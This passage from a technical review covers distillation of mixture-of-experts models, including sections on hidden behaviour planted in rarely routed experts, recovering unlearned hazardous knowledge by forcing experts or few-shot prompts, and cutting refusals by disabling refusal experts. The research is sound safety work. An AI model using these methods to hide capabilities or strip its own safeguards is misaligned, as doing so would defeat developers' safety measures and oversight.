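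Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer then varied the number of experts in the teacher. The table gives each model's loss (the average negative log-probability of the correct token), so lower is better. T5-Base had a loss of 1.636 without a teacher.

| Teacher's parameters | Teacher's loss | Student's loss | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion | 1.505 | 1.587 | 37% |
| 3.8 billion | 1.444 | 1.579 | 30% |
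| 7.4 billion | 1.432 | 1.582 | 27% |
| 14.7 billion | 1.427 | 1.578 | 28% |

Between the smallest and largest teachers, the teacher's loss fell by 0.078, but the student's fell by only 0.009. The student therefore gained little of what the additional experts contributed. It may have been too small to learn more, and Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer expected that larger students would be needed to keep as much of the better teachers' advantage. But without results for a larger student, we can't rule out that the same student needed more training.

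The share was similar on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. A fine-tuned teacher scored 81.3, T5-Base 74.6 and the distilled student 76.6, so the student kept 30 per cent of the teacher's gain over T5-Base.

Xue and colleagues kept more by also building the student's feed-forward network from the teacher's experts. Their best method breaks each expert's weight matrix into components, keeps the largest ones and adds the results together. It uses only the weights, so it needs no calibration set and a rarely routed expert counts as much as a frequently routed one. However, every expert then affects every input, which adds noise.

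On ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, the smaller student kept 21 per cent of the teacher's advantage with distillation alone, 47 per cent with copied weights alone and 62 per cent with both. On four language tasks, the combination kept 88 per cent and distillation alone kept 26 per cent. But the teacher was only 0.68 points ahead on those tasks, so a change of 0.1 points in the student's score would move the share by about 15 percentage points. The models were also tiny, with 12 million parameters in the language student and 26 million in its teacher.

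### Why a better teacher may not produce a better student

The earlier comparison between dense and MoE teachers was hard to interpret because the dense teacher and the student had a common origin. Artetxe, Bhosale and colleagues (2021) made a fairer comparison in *Efficient Large Scale Language Modeling with Mixtures of Experts*. They trained dense and MoE models with the same basic design, then distilled several into dense students with 125 million parameters. The table shows perplexity on text like the training data (lower is better) and the computation used to train each teacher, in the study's units.

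| Teacher | Teacher's perplexity | Cost of teacher | Student's perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 16.01 |
| MoE, 15 billion | 12.58 | 0.43 | 15.20 |
| Dense, 355 million | 15.14 | 1.06 | 14.88 |
| Dense, 1.3 billion | 12.48 | 3.57 | 14.67 |
| MoE, 52 billion | 9.58 | 1.30 | 14.64 |
| Dense, 2.7 billion | 10.92 | 7.08 | 14.62 |

The two perplexity columns come from separate evaluations, so we can compare teachers with teachers and students with students, but not across the columns.

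The smaller MoE predicted text about as well as the 1.3-billion-parameter dense teacher, but its student did clearly worse than the dense teacher's. It also did worse than the student of the 355-million-parameter dense model, which was a much weaker predictor. The larger MoE had the lowest perplexity of any teacher in the table, yet its student only roughly tied with those of the two largest dense models. An MoE's predictive advantage therefore seems harder to pass on to a student than a dense model's.

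The larger MoE teacher took about a third as much compute to train as the 1.3-billion-parameter dense teacher and produced an equally good student.

One possible reason students lose some of an MoE teacher's advantage is that part of it is detailed memory of the training text, which a small student has little room to store. The largest MoE that Artetxe and colleagues trained, with 1.1 trillion parameters, had a much lower perplexity than its dense counterpart on text like the training data (6.80 against 9.82). On a collection of mathematics exercises, which looked very different from that data, its perplexity was only slightly lower (7.63 against 7.66).

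### Why facts may be harder to keep than reasoning

A simple counting argument shows why a student can run out of room. Suppose a teacher has memorised yes-or-no answers to n unrelated questions. There are 2ⁿ possible sets of answers. A student with W parameters of c bits each can represent at most 2^(cW) different functions, so being able to store any set of answers requires

$$cW \ge n$$

No transfer set or training loss can remove this limit. It also applies to MoE models, but they can store answers in all their parameters while using only a few at a time.

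Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture of Parrots*, use this argument and also prove that a one-layer MoE with K experts can memorise n labelled sequences with roughly

$$\frac{n}{K} + Km$$

active parameters, where m is the size of the vector that represents a token. The formula leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. For 100 million sequences, with m = 100 and K = 1,000, it gives 200,000 active parameters, whereas a dense model would need something like 100 million. A dense student the size of the MoE's active part would therefore be much too small.

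Researchers trained small models to memorise phone books of random names and numbers. The largest phone book that a model could recall with over 90 per cent accuracy depended on its total number of parameters, whether or not it was a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model. One MoE with 42 million active parameters outperformed a dense model with ten times as many parameters. When the task was to find the shortest path through a new network of 50 points, accuracy depended mainly on active parameters, and extra experts helped little.

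Larger models trained on about 65 billion tokens showed a similar contrast. Scores on questions about the world rose with total parameters, but MoEs did worse on commonsense and mathematics tests than dense models with the same number of total parameters. The contrast was less clear when Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer compared an MoE with a dense model that used the same computation per token. The MoE was 6.2 points better at recalling trivia, but also 6.7 points better on Winogrande, a commonsense test.

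Jelassi and colleagues trained all their models from scratch, so applying their results to distillation requires inference. If a dense student has about as many parameters as its teacher activates per token, we should expect it to come closer to the teacher in reasoning than in factual recall. Average perplexity might not reveal the difference, because among their models with equal perplexity, the MoEs answered more factual questions correctly than the dense models and did about equally well on reasoning.

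A student too small to store every fact in the transfer set would probably lose the rare ones. Suppose the set contains 10,000 unrelated facts and the student has room for 1,000. Training minimises the average loss, which is lowest when the student stores the 1,000 facts that come up most often. A rare fact may therefore be missing from the student even if the router selected the right experts and the fact appeared clearly in the teacher's output.

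MoE students can apparently run short of capacity too. *DeepSpeed-MoE* (2022) reports that a student with the same kind of MoE design as its teacher but shallower experts was less accurate after distillation than an identical student trained from scratch. The suggested reason is that the student was too small to both match the teacher and predict the real text, so matching the teacher made it worse at predicting the text.

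### What happened to rarer languages

Translation offers the best evidence on uncommon inputs, because researchers can score each language separately. The developers of NLLB-200, the 202-language MoE described earlier, distilled it into dense students of 1.3 billion and 615 million parameters. They ran the teacher during the students' training because generating translations in advance for so many language pairs would have taken too much time and computation.

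*No Language Left Behind* (2022) reports that the larger student scored 1.4 chrF++ points below the teacher and 0.5 points above the same model trained without a teacher. It kept about 26 per cent of the teacher's advantage over that baseline. The smaller student scored 3.7 points below the teacher and 0.3 above its own baseline, so it kept only about 8 per cent.

Distillation helped most in low-resource and very low-resource languages, which is evidence against the idea that students always lose the rarest behaviour first. Perhaps the teacher's predictions are most useful where there are few real translations to learn from. But a larger improvement over the baseline doesn't mean that the student kept a larger share of the teacher's advantage, because the teacher may have been further ahead in those languages.

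The benefit also seems to persist in later use. *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026) found that the distilled 1.3-billion-parameter model translated Esperanto slightly better than the undistilled one.

*Beyond Distillation* (2021) reports results for individual translation directions. The teacher had 32 experts per MoE layer and 533 million parameters, and the dense students had 142 million. The transfer set consisted of source sentences from the teacher's training data. The table gives BLEU scores, which also measure overlap with a reference translation, from 0 to 100.

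| Direction | Dense baseline | MoE teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to French | 36.1 | 40.1 | 37.3 |
| French to English | 34.1 | 36.4 | 33.2 |
| English to German | 22.0 | 26.7 | 25.1 |
| German to English | 28.6 | 31.2 | 29.3 |
| English to Romanian | 23.9 | 26.5 | 24.6 |
| Romanian to English | 33.4 | 33.7 | 34.6 |
| English to Hindi | 10.4 | 11.5 | 13.9 |
| Hindi to English | 19.2 | 19.8 | 17.6 |

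On average, the students kept about 43 per cent of the teacher's advantage. The study gives 32.25 per cent, apparently because it divided by the advantage of a different and slightly better MoE. Results varied widely by translation direction. The students beat their teacher in two directions, one of them involving Hindi, and fell below the baseline trained without a teacher in two others, including the other Hindi direction. The students also seem to have trained only on these eight directions, whereas the baseline covered 30, so some of their gains may reflect an easier task.

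The teacher was trained on these sentences, and its router presumably sent them to the experts that had learned from them. A lack of expert coverage is therefore unlikely to explain the losses.

### How to tell coverage loss from capacity loss

Two controls can separate the causes. A researcher could give the same student more text from the rare domain, replacing other text to keep the amount of training the same. Or they could give the same text to a larger student. Both students should have the same pre-training data, because otherwise the larger one may have learned the answers before distillation.

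| Change | Result | Likely cause of the original loss |
|---|---|---|
| More rare-domain text | Rare-domain score rises, other scores hold steady | Coverage |
| More rare-domain text | Rare-domain score rises, other scores fall | Capacity, with rare text losing the competition for space |
| More rare-domain text | Nothing changes | Capacity, or a training signal that doesn't show the behaviour |
| Larger student | Rare-domain score rises | Capacity |
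| Larger student | Rare-domain score stays the same | Coverage |

The second row is easy to misread. In the example with room for 1,000 facts, repeating a rare fact often enough would get it into the student but push out another. If the researcher tested only the rare fact, this would look like the repair of a coverage loss, so the researcher also has to test the rest of the student's knowledge.

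A larger student may also generalise better to text it hasn't seen, so an improvement doesn't prove that the smaller student lacked capacity. Training both sizes on both transfer sets would give a clearer answer. If only the larger student benefits from the extra text, the behaviour was missing both because the original transfer set didn't cover it and because the smaller student lacked the capacity to learn it.

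NLLB-200 provides an example of the second control, though only for average scores. Roughly doubling the student's size narrowed its gap to the teacher by 2.3 points. When trained without a teacher, the larger model still beat the smaller one by 2.1 points, so most of the improvement came from size. Koishekenov and colleagues' baseline, a 3.3-billion-parameter dense model with the teacher's architecture but no experts, came within one point of the full MoE on 53 languages. Capacity therefore seems to explain most of the average loss. None of the studies described here appears to have tried the first control, which would require varying how much of a rare domain the transfer set contains.

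A student can also fall short because it hasn't trained for long enough. After about 4 billion tokens, the best dense student that Kim, Yun and colleagues made from Qwen3-30B-A3B was still well behind Qwen3-1.7B, a model about half its size. The student had room to improve, so the gap between it and the teacher is weak evidence of a capacity limit. The gap doesn't show a lack of coverage either, because a student needs time to learn even what its transfer set contains.

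### Recent dense students

DeepSeek-R1's dense students trained on roughly 800,000 samples. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes how DeepSeek-AI assembled a set of this size for R1 itself. A partly trained version of R1, which had been rewarded for accuracy, correct format and keeping to one language, generated candidate answers. DeepSeek-AI kept the best answers and mixed them with non-reasoning data.

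The emphasis on reasoning probably reduced the share of everything else in the samples, and the selection of answers removed behaviour that R1 shows mainly when it makes mistakes. Rewarding the use of one language may also have removed some mixed-language text, and with it some unusual routing. A random selection of ordinary prompts of the same size would include a type of prompt that occurs once in 100,000 about eight times, and would have a 45 per cent chance of missing one that occurs once in a million.

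Based on the transfer set, we expect these students to resemble R1 most closely on reasoning problems, and less closely on obscure facts, uncommon languages or unfamiliar software tools. Testing this prediction would require comparing each student on those tasks with R1 and with the same student before distillation.

Jelassi and colleagues found that, in mathematics, MoEs with more than 159 million parameters had a larger gap than dense models between accuracy on training problems and accuracy on new ones. If a developer distils on problems the teacher has already seen, the teacher's outputs may depend more on memory than on a method the student could use elsewhere.

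Qwen3's small dense models are harder to use as evidence because it is unclear which of them had an MoE teacher in the second phase of distillation. We therefore can't trace a weakness in one of them to an MoE teacher's experts.

### Do the teacher's routing patterns reappear in students?

A dense student has no router, but an MoE student might learn to route text as its teacher does. In *Leave It to the Experts*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that distillation passes on such "structural habits", and that a developer could use them to detect whether someone has distilled a model without permission.

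Researchers trained two copies of OLMoE on each of nine datasets covering code, mathematics, science and riddles. In each pair, one copy learned from text generated by DeepSeek-R1 and the other was trained without it. The researchers then tried to identify the distilled copy by comparing each copy's routing with R1's.

However, they treated R1 as a model that returns only text, so they couldn't observe its routing. They trained another MoE, Moonlight-16B-A3B, to imitate R1's answers to 280 prompts, and recorded Moonlight's routing instead. For each model, they measured how often the last MoE layer selected each expert in each subject, and how often it selected each pair of experts together. Because the numbering of experts is arbitrary, they then matched the two models' experts in the way that made these patterns most similar.

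The distilled copy was closer to the stand-in in eight of the nine pairs. The reported accuracy of 94 per cent is an average over the four subject groups. Random guessing would get at least eight pairs right about 2 per cent of the time. When Li and colleagues also trained a stand-in for each student, they identified the distilled copy in all nine pairs.

This is reasonable evidence that training on R1's text has a detectable effect on the student, but weak evidence that the student reproduces R1's own routing. Both the stand-in and the distilled copies had learned to write like R1, and models may route alike because they write alike. An existing method that looks only at writing style got seven of the nine pairs right. The routing differences were also clearest on general instructions and much weaker on specialised mathematics and code prompts, even for students trained on those subjects.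 Li and colleagues suggest that the main changes are in how the models process instructions rather than in the subject matter.

Rarely routed experts would hardly affect the result, because the comparison uses selection frequencies. If the router selects an expert for one token in a million, the 280 prompts would probably never activate it. A better test would use an MoE teacher whose router researchers can inspect. They would train one MoE student on the teacher's text and another on the same text paraphrased by an unrelated model. They would then check whether inputs that activate the same rare expert in the teacher also share an expert in each student.

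## Whether hidden capabilities in unused experts survive distillation

A teacher may have capabilities that ordinary use doesn't show. For example, its developer may have tried to remove dangerous knowledge but only made it harder to reach, or may have deliberately moved it into a few experts. If the transfer set doesn't bring out such a capability, a student that starts from random weights should lack it, but one that starts from weights containing it may well keep it. Part of the evidence comes from dense models, because the MoE studies below are about removing capabilities rather than distilling them.

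### How unlearning changes which experts a model uses

Unlearning means training a model to lose particular knowledge without retraining it from scratch. A typical method makes the model worse at predicting text on the unwanted subject (the forget text) while keeping it good at predicting other text (the retain text). Researchers often test the result on WMDP, a set of four-choice questions about hazardous biology and computer security, where guessing scores 25 per cent.

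Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SEUF*, applied four unlearning methods to Qwen1.5-MoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and two dense models. The MoE models generally lost more of their other abilities than the dense models did. With the simplest method, Qwen1.5-MoE's accuracy fell from 41.9 to 29.5 per cent on WMDP, but also from 59.8 to 33.9 per cent on MMLU, the broad exam.

The cause seems to be a change in routing. On the forget text, the original DeepSeek-V2-Lite sent most tokens in each layer to between 6 and 9 of its 64 experts. As unlearning went on, the router replaced more and more of these experts with others. This happened even when Zhuang and colleagues froze the routers, because routing also depends on the vectors from earlier layers, which had changed. They conclude that the knowledge stays in the original experts while the training damages experts that never held it.

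They inferred this from the routing, but one of their control runs supports it more directly. When they trained only the routers, Qwen1.5-MoE's accuracy on WMDP fell to 25.3 per cent, although the experts' weights hadn't changed. Putting the old routers back would have fully restored the model. But its accuracy on MMLU also fell, to 29.8 per cent, so this run disrupted routing in general rather than hiding only one subject.

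### How much knowledge the bypassed experts keep

In *GRIP*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how much unlearning changed routing on retain text, which the model was supposed to handle as before. For each token, they divided the number of experts selected both before and after unlearning by the number selected at either time. With four standard unlearning methods on Qwen3-30B-A3B, this ratio averaged between 0.21 and 0.45, which corresponds to keeping roughly three to five of the original eight experts.

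They then made the unlearned model answer questions about the material it was meant to forget, using the experts that the original router would have selected. In a separate test, they left the routing unchanged and put five worked examples in the prompt. The table gives accuracy on WMDP in per cent. SEUF is Zhuang and colleagues' own method, which trains one heavily used expert and pushes the router to keep selecting it. GRIP limits changes to the router so that text the model should retain still goes to its original experts.

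| Unlearning method | Normal use | Original experts forced | Five examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 26 | 37 | 38 |
| SEUF | 25 | 33 | 33 |
| GRIP | 24 | 27 | 28 |

Forcing the model to use the original experts after standard unlearning recovered 11 points, so those experts had kept some of the knowledge. The test may understate how much they kept, because their inputs came from layers that unlearning had altered.

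The last column matters more for distillation because it shows that a few examples in the prompt recovered as much as forcing the experts did, so ordinary inputs could still elicit at least some of the knowledge. If a transfer set included quiz-style prompts on the subject, the teacher's outputs might pass some of that knowledge to the student.

The table also casts doubt on Zhuang and colleagues' finding that unlearning a single expert is best. Their method preserved general ability much better than the standard methods, and an automated prompt search recovered nothing from their version of DeepSeek-V2-Lite on a different benchmark. But Zhu and colleagues recovered 8 points, which suggests that other experts had also held some of the knowledge.

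Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, compared expert use on WMDP's forget text and on Wikipedia articles in three MoE models. Experts that were busy on the forget text were often little used on Wikipedia. They show that the gradient for an expert e during unlearning is

$$-p^{f}_e\, \bar g^{f}_e + \lambda\, p^{r}_e\, \bar g^{r}_e$$

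where p is the expert's selection frequency on forget (f) or retain (r) text, ḡ is the average gradient over the tokens routed to it, and λ is the weight given to the retain text. Suppose the router selects an expert for 30 per cent of the forget tokens and 1 per cent of the retain tokens. With λ = 1, the pressure to forget has 30 times the weight of the pressure to preserve whatever else the expert does. For a developer who distils on Wikipedia, the same mismatch means that the transfer set would seldom use the experts most involved in the hazardous subject.

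### Distilling a model after unlearning

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether a student inherits knowledge that unlearning has only suppressed in its teacher. All their models were dense. They trained one model, with 100 million parameters, on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, then made it unlearn Korean. They made another, with 300 million parameters, unlearn multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

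One of their three unlearning methods, MaxEnt, trains the model to be as uncertain as possible about the next token of the forget text. It raised the model's loss from 3.47 to 12.38 on Korean, but only from 4.94 to 4.99 on English.

They distilled each unlearned model into a randomly initialized student with the same architecture, using forward KL. The transfer set was the teacher's own pre-training text, so half of it was Korean in the language setting. They then trained the teachers and students on the forget text for 500 steps and measured how quickly the lost ability returned, taking the best result from ten learning rates at each point.

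The unlearned teachers recovered quickly. Their students took much longer, and some learned about as slowly as a model that had never seen the forget text. Distillation helped least with arithmetic under RMU, a method that scrambles a model's internal representations of the forget text. The RMU teacher was already poor before distillation, scoring 62 per cent on addition and subtraction and 6.8 per cent on multiplication and division, compared with 80 and 1.3 per cent for the MaxEnt teacher.

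Another experiment by Lee and colleagues shows that two students with different starting weights can give nearly the same outputs and still differ in what they can easily learn. The teacher had never seen the forget text. One student started from random weights, and the other was a model that already knew the subject to be forgotten. Both learned to match the teacher's outputs almost perfectly, on forget text as well as retain text. But when Lee and colleagues trained them on the forget text, the second student regained its old ability much faster than the first student learned it.

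Distilling into random weights took as many training steps as pre-training had. Lee and colleagues' cheaper method, UNDO, only partly erases the unlearned model before distilling the original version of it back in. The student starts from

$$(1-\alpha)\,\theta + \alpha\beta N$$

where θ is the unlearned model's weights, N is random noise, β sets the size of the noise and α sets how much of the old model to erase. A higher α made the ability harder to recover but required more training to repair the student. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, at 60 to 80 per cent of the computing cost.

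The results were less impressive with a pre-trained model, Gemma-2-2B. Lee and colleagues distilled it on 300 million tokens of web pages, Wikipedia articles and instructions, only 0.015 per cent of the amount used to pre-train it. With α = 0.25, the model became more resistant to relearning hazardous knowledge but lost about 5 points on MMLU, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. With α = 0.6, the model never recovered, and its MMLU accuracy stayed at chance.

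The main finding should carry over to MoE teachers, because a student with random initial weights receives only the teacher's outputs. The case is even stronger for experts that the router never selects on the transfer set, since the earlier derivation shows that they have no effect on the student.

Two features of the experiments may not carry over. First, the transfer sets in the language and arithmetic settings included forget text, so the students learned directly to imitate the teacher's ignorance. Students don't get this training when a developer distils on ordinary text, as Lee and colleagues did with Gemma-2-2B. That makes little difference to a student with random weights, which has no knowledge to lose, but most small models used as students are already pre-trained. If such a model learned something hazardous in pre-training, distillation on unrelated text does not specifically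 train it to forget. Second, the students were as large as their teachers, so the results provide little evidence about much smaller students.

### Capabilities confined to removable experts

Developers can also deliberately separate a capability from the rest of a model. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) do this during pre-training by reserving some parameters for a chosen subject, so that they can later erase those parameters and the knowledge with them. They found that text on the subject mainly updated the reserved parameters even when it was unlabelled.

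Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, start from a finished MoE model instead. Their method, REX, works as follows:

1. In each layer, find the eight experts whose selection frequency is most elevated on hazardous text compared with general text, and add a copy of each.
2. Train the model on both kinds of text. Hazardous text updates only the added experts and the routers. General text updates only the original experts and the routers, with the added experts switched off.
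3. Meanwhile, penalise the routers for sending hazardous text away from the added experts or general text towards them.
4. Remove the added experts and apply a short round of RMU to what remains.

The table gives accuracy on WMDP's biology questions for versions of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The last column shows the effect of fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of instructions, from which Jin and colleagues had removed the life-science portions.

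| Version | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2 | 84.0 |
| RMU only | 41.6 | 78.8 |
| Added experts removed, no RMU | 62.9 | – |
| Added experts removed, then RMU | 32.4 | 63.0 |
| Same, but with the added experts put back during fine-tuning and then removed | 32.4 | 42.8 |

When Jin and colleagues put the added experts back into the model, its accuracy rose from 32.4 to 80.8 per cent. The two versions differ only in those 320 experts, eight in each of 40 layers, so the result is unusually clear evidence that a capability can depend on a particular group of experts.

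Even so, the separation was far from complete. Removing the added experts without RMU left the model with about two-thirds of its original advantage over guessing, which means much of the knowledge was still in the original experts, the attention modules or other shared parameters. RMU then lowered the score to 32.4 per cent, but fine-tuning on unrelated text raised it to 63.0, almost exactly its level before RMU. Another model, Intern-S2, also recovered (64.3 per cent before RMU and 64.6 after fine-tuning). Gemma 4 recovered less, reaching 55.7 per cent after fine-tuning, compared with 70.2 earlier. RMU therefore seems to have suppressed much of the remaining knowledge rather than erased it, whereas the knowledge removed with the added experts was harder to restore.

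The routers didn't fully separate the two kinds of text either. On general text, Intern-S2's routers still gave the added biology experts 20.2 per cent of the weight among selected experts. A transfer set of ordinary web pages would therefore provide expert coverage by using these experts regularly, but probably little behaviour coverage, because it would draw out little of their knowledge of hazardous biology.

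### What to expect from different students

Research has shown that hidden behaviour can also be planted in experts that normal inputs do not activate. This affects distillation in the same way as hidden knowledge does, and the effect depends mainly on how the student is initialised.

*A student with random weights* should lack the behaviour if the transfer set is ordinary text on which the router never selects the experts involved. The derivation covers this case. If unlearning has left knowledge in experts that the router now bypasses, that knowledge is a risk for anyone who has the teacher's weights, but it shouldn't reach this student.

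A pre-trained student won't learn the behaviour from the teacher under the same conditions, but it may have learned something similar during pre-training. This is a realistic worry for knowledge that appears in public text, but much less so for a planted behaviour, unless the student's pre-training data contained it.

*A dense student built from copied experts* may inherit the behaviour through their weights. Some of the scores described earlier favour experts that the router selects rarely but confidently. If the calibration set contained a little text on the hidden subject, these scores could select the experts that a developer would want to leave out. If it contained none, the scores probably wouldn't select them. Distillation changes every copied expert, but that might not be enough to remove a capability. In Lee and colleagues' arithmetic setting, partly erasing the weights gave meaningful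 protection only when α was at least 0.55.

*An MoE student that keeps the teacher's experts and router* carries the greatest risk. By the same reasoning as in Xie and colleagues' formula, the gradient for each copied expert is proportional to how often the student's router selects it on the transfer set, so an expert that is never selected gets no gradient. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, may still affect it, but with a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay setting of 0.1, the expert's weights would shrink by only about 10 per cent over 10,000 steps. The hidden behaviour could survive distillation almost unchanged and would appear whenever an input led the router to select that expert.

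### Why a clean student says little about its teacher

Suppose a developer can't easily inspect a teacher, so distils it and looks for hidden behaviour in the student. Let p be the probability, before the test, that the teacher hides something, and let s be the probability that the student would then show it. If the student turns out clean, the probability that the teacher hides something becomes

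$$\frac{p\,(1-s)}{1-ps}$$

With p = 5 per cent and s = 90 per cent, a clean student lowers the probability to about 0.5 per cent, which is useful evidence. With s = 10 per cent, the probability only falls to 4.5 per cent. If the router never selects the relevant experts on the transfer set and nothing about the behaviour is stored elsewhere, then s = 0 for a student trained from random weights, and a clean result leaves the probability at 5 per cent.

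If a student shows the behaviour after distillation, that doesn't prove it came from the teacher unless the developer has checked that the student didn't show it before.

### Routes by which hidden behaviour can still pass

The most obvious way for a hidden capability to reach the student is through the transfer set. A large collection of web text may contain a few documents on the relevant subject, and in on-policy distillation the student's own text may happen to touch on it.

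A hidden capability could also reach the student through the teacher's shared parameters. Jin and colleagues tried hard to move hazardous knowledge into removable experts, but much of it stayed in the rest of the model. Behaviour that nobody has tried to confine is probably even more spread out. The teacher's outputs on other subjects might then carry faint traces of it, and research on subliminal learning suggests that these traces matter most when the teacher and student come from the same base model.

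A developer could also reactivate idle experts by accident. The methods described earlier activate more of the teacher's experts to expose knowledge that the router normally leaves out, and this can include knowledge that someone tried to remove. Zhu and colleagues' test with forced experts shows that changing which experts are selected can restore some of what unlearning had suppressed. The risk is probably small on unrelated text but could be considerable on prompts about the unlearned subject.

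### A test using removable experts

The studies above don't test these predictions directly. Lee and colleagues distilled unlearned models, but only dense ones. The MoE studies show that knowledge can survive in bypassed experts or depend on added ones, but they don't show whether a student would inherit that knowledge. None of these studies tests whether a copied expert keeps a hidden capability through distillation, or whether activating more experts could pass one on.

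Jin and colleagues' models would suit such a test, because the versions with and without the added experts are otherwise identical. A researcher could use the same general text to distil each version into a copy of the same randomly initialised student, then train both students on biology and compare how quickly they learn. Accuracy on WMDP before the biology training might not reveal a difference, since small students of either teacher could score close to chance.

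If the full teacher's student learned faster, general text would have transferred something from the added experts. The researcher could then remove every document on which the full teacher's router selects an added expert, and repeat the test. The two teachers would give identical outputs on the remaining documents, so their students should be identical too. Removing these documents might leave very few for a teacher like Intern-S2, which often uses its added experts on general text. In that case, the researcher would first have to train the router to send less general text to those experts.

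A third student could start from copies of the full teacher's experts and router and train on the same filtered text. If it answered biology questions well while the students that started from random weights did not, the capability would have come from the copied weights rather than the teacher's outputs.

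## Whether refusals and other safety training reach the student

A student can also fail to learn behaviour that its developer wants, such as refusing to help with a crime, if the transfer set doesn't cover it. The best-documented case is DeepSeek-R1. Its six dense students show almost none of its political refusals, and several answer many plainly harmful questions. Rarely routed experts are probably not the main reason, because the router seems to select the experts that support refusal fairly often, and a student can learn to refuse from surprisingly few examples if its transfer set includes them.

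### Which experts support refusal

In *SAFEx* (2025), researchers searched four MoE models for experts that control refusals. They recorded which experts each model used most on plain harmful requests and on disguised versions that the model often failed to refuse. They repeated the count on several random samples and kept only the experts that ranked near the top every time. They classed an expert as controlling refusals if it ranked near the top for plain requests but not for disguised ones. They then disabled these experts and measured how often the model still refused plain requests.

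| Model | Experts disabled | Refusals before | Refusals after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 12 of 6,144 | 93.6% | 71.6% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 5 of 1,440 | 87.4% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 5 of 1,728 | 85.2% | 64.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2 of 256 | 70.8% | 51.2% |

A fall of about 20 points is large for so few experts, but each model still refused about three-quarters as often as before. Most refusals therefore didn't depend on these experts alone. The results include no test with randomly chosen experts, so some of the fall may come from disrupting the model in general. This is a particular concern for Mixtral, where an average expert processes a quarter of all tokens. But when the researchers picked experts without repeated sampling, disabling the 15 they chose in Qwen3-30B-A3B lowered refusals only to 86.6 per cent. This suggests that the choice of experts matters.

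Dahlke, Klagges and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Tunable Experts*, tested whether disabling a few experts in DeepSeek-R1 would reduce its refusals. They asked it 756 questions about what happened at various times and places, some of them politically sensitive. From its 14,848 routed experts, they picked the ten whose use most distinguished the questions it refused. With those ten disabled, R1 answered about 40 per cent of the questions it had refused, compared with 9 per cent when ten random experts were disabled. On a separate set of 1,360 sensitive prompts, R1 with the selected experts disabled answered 52 per cent of those it had refused. Its scores on a general conversation test didn't fall.

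This is good evidence that a few experts contribute to R1's political refusals, but about half of the refusals remained without them. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Marbut, Wheeler and Olson, 2026) helps explain why. It compares expert use on harmful and harmless prompts in gpt-oss-20b, Mixtral and OLMoE, counting only the top-ranked expert for each token. In gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE, most experts were used about equally on both kinds of prompt, but use of a few differed clearly between the two.

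In gpt-oss-20b, however, the top expert has only 1.1 times the weight of the fourth, so all four selected experts contribute almost equally. When Marbut and colleagues counted all four, most of the apparent concentration disappeared. They also found that part of the refusal signal bypasses the experts, and that this part seems to grow when the system prompt includes safety instructions.

The router can be responsible for safe behaviour too. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, report that ordinary safety training can work by sending harmful requests to experts that already respond safely, while the experts that respond unsafely stay as they were. When they restored the original routing, the safety gains collapsed. (They use "safety-critical" for the experts that are most active when a model wrongly complies, almost the reverse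 of its meaning in *SAFEx*.)

A dense student learns from the teacher's answers, so it doesn't matter whether a refusal came from repaired experts or from rerouting. It could matter a great deal for an MoE student that starts from the teacher's weights, because if distillation on harmless text shifted the router, harmful requests might reach the unrepaired experts again. None of these studies tests whether this happens.

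### Whether refusal experts are rarely routed

The evidence so far suggests that the router does not neglect the refusal experts on ordinary text. If it did, a transfer set of harmless prompts might leave them out entirely. The method in *SAFEx* can only find experts that are among the most used on harmful requests, and the paper describes expert use on harmless requests as similar. Harmful and harmless questions also share features such as grammar and much of their vocabulary.

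Dahlke and colleagues chose their ten experts for a difference in use between refused and answered questions, so the router might select these experts less often. But an expert could score high on that measure and still be used often on all kinds of text, and the comparison covered only one type of question. None of these studies reports how often the router selects refusal experts on a large body of ordinary text. Researchers have already identified the experts, so they would only need to count the selections.

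If the experts used in refusals turn out to be frequently routed, a transfer set of mathematics and code would activate them without containing any refusals. A developer who found no gaps in the expert counts could still end up with a student that doesn't refuse.

### What happened to DeepSeek-R1's political refusals

In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 English prompts, mostly about Chinese politics, that R1 censors and three models from other developers answer normally. In 97 per cent of cases R1 skips its usual reasoning and gives a stock statement favourable to China, and in the rest it refuses outright. This section counts both as "political refusals". R1 censors every prompt in this set because the prompts were selected that way. Its behaviour was very consistent on a balanced set of new prompts covering 96 sensitive topics, where it censored more than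 90 per cent of the prompts on each of 86 topics.

The six dense students censored between 0.15 and 0.30 per cent of the 10,030 prompts, or about 15 to 30 prompts each. The largest student, with 70 billion parameters, had the lowest rate. DeepSeek-V3, an earlier MoE model that DeepSeek-AI used in training R1, censored about 13 per cent. When the students censored a prompt, they usually produced some reasoning before refusing or giving a stock answer. Most of the prompts they censored were about the Tiananmen Square massacre.

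The students almost completely dropped R1's censorship, but a second experiment by Naseh and colleagues shows that small models can learn it. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 reasoning examples and a few prompts about Taiwan with R1's censored answers, then tested it on 200 other prompts about Taiwan.

| Censored examples added | Prompts censored by the student |
|---|---|
| 10, chosen at random | 82.0% |
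| 10, chosen to cover varied questions | 84.5% |
| 10, with one fixed refusal as the answer | 98.5% |
| 30, chosen at random | 95.5% |

The student's score on competition maths fell from 84.6 to 81.0 per cent with ten added examples, but adding just one gave the same score, so the examples probably didn't crowd out other skills. They did make the student censor more prompts on other sensitive subjects and sometimes answer science questions without reasoning first.

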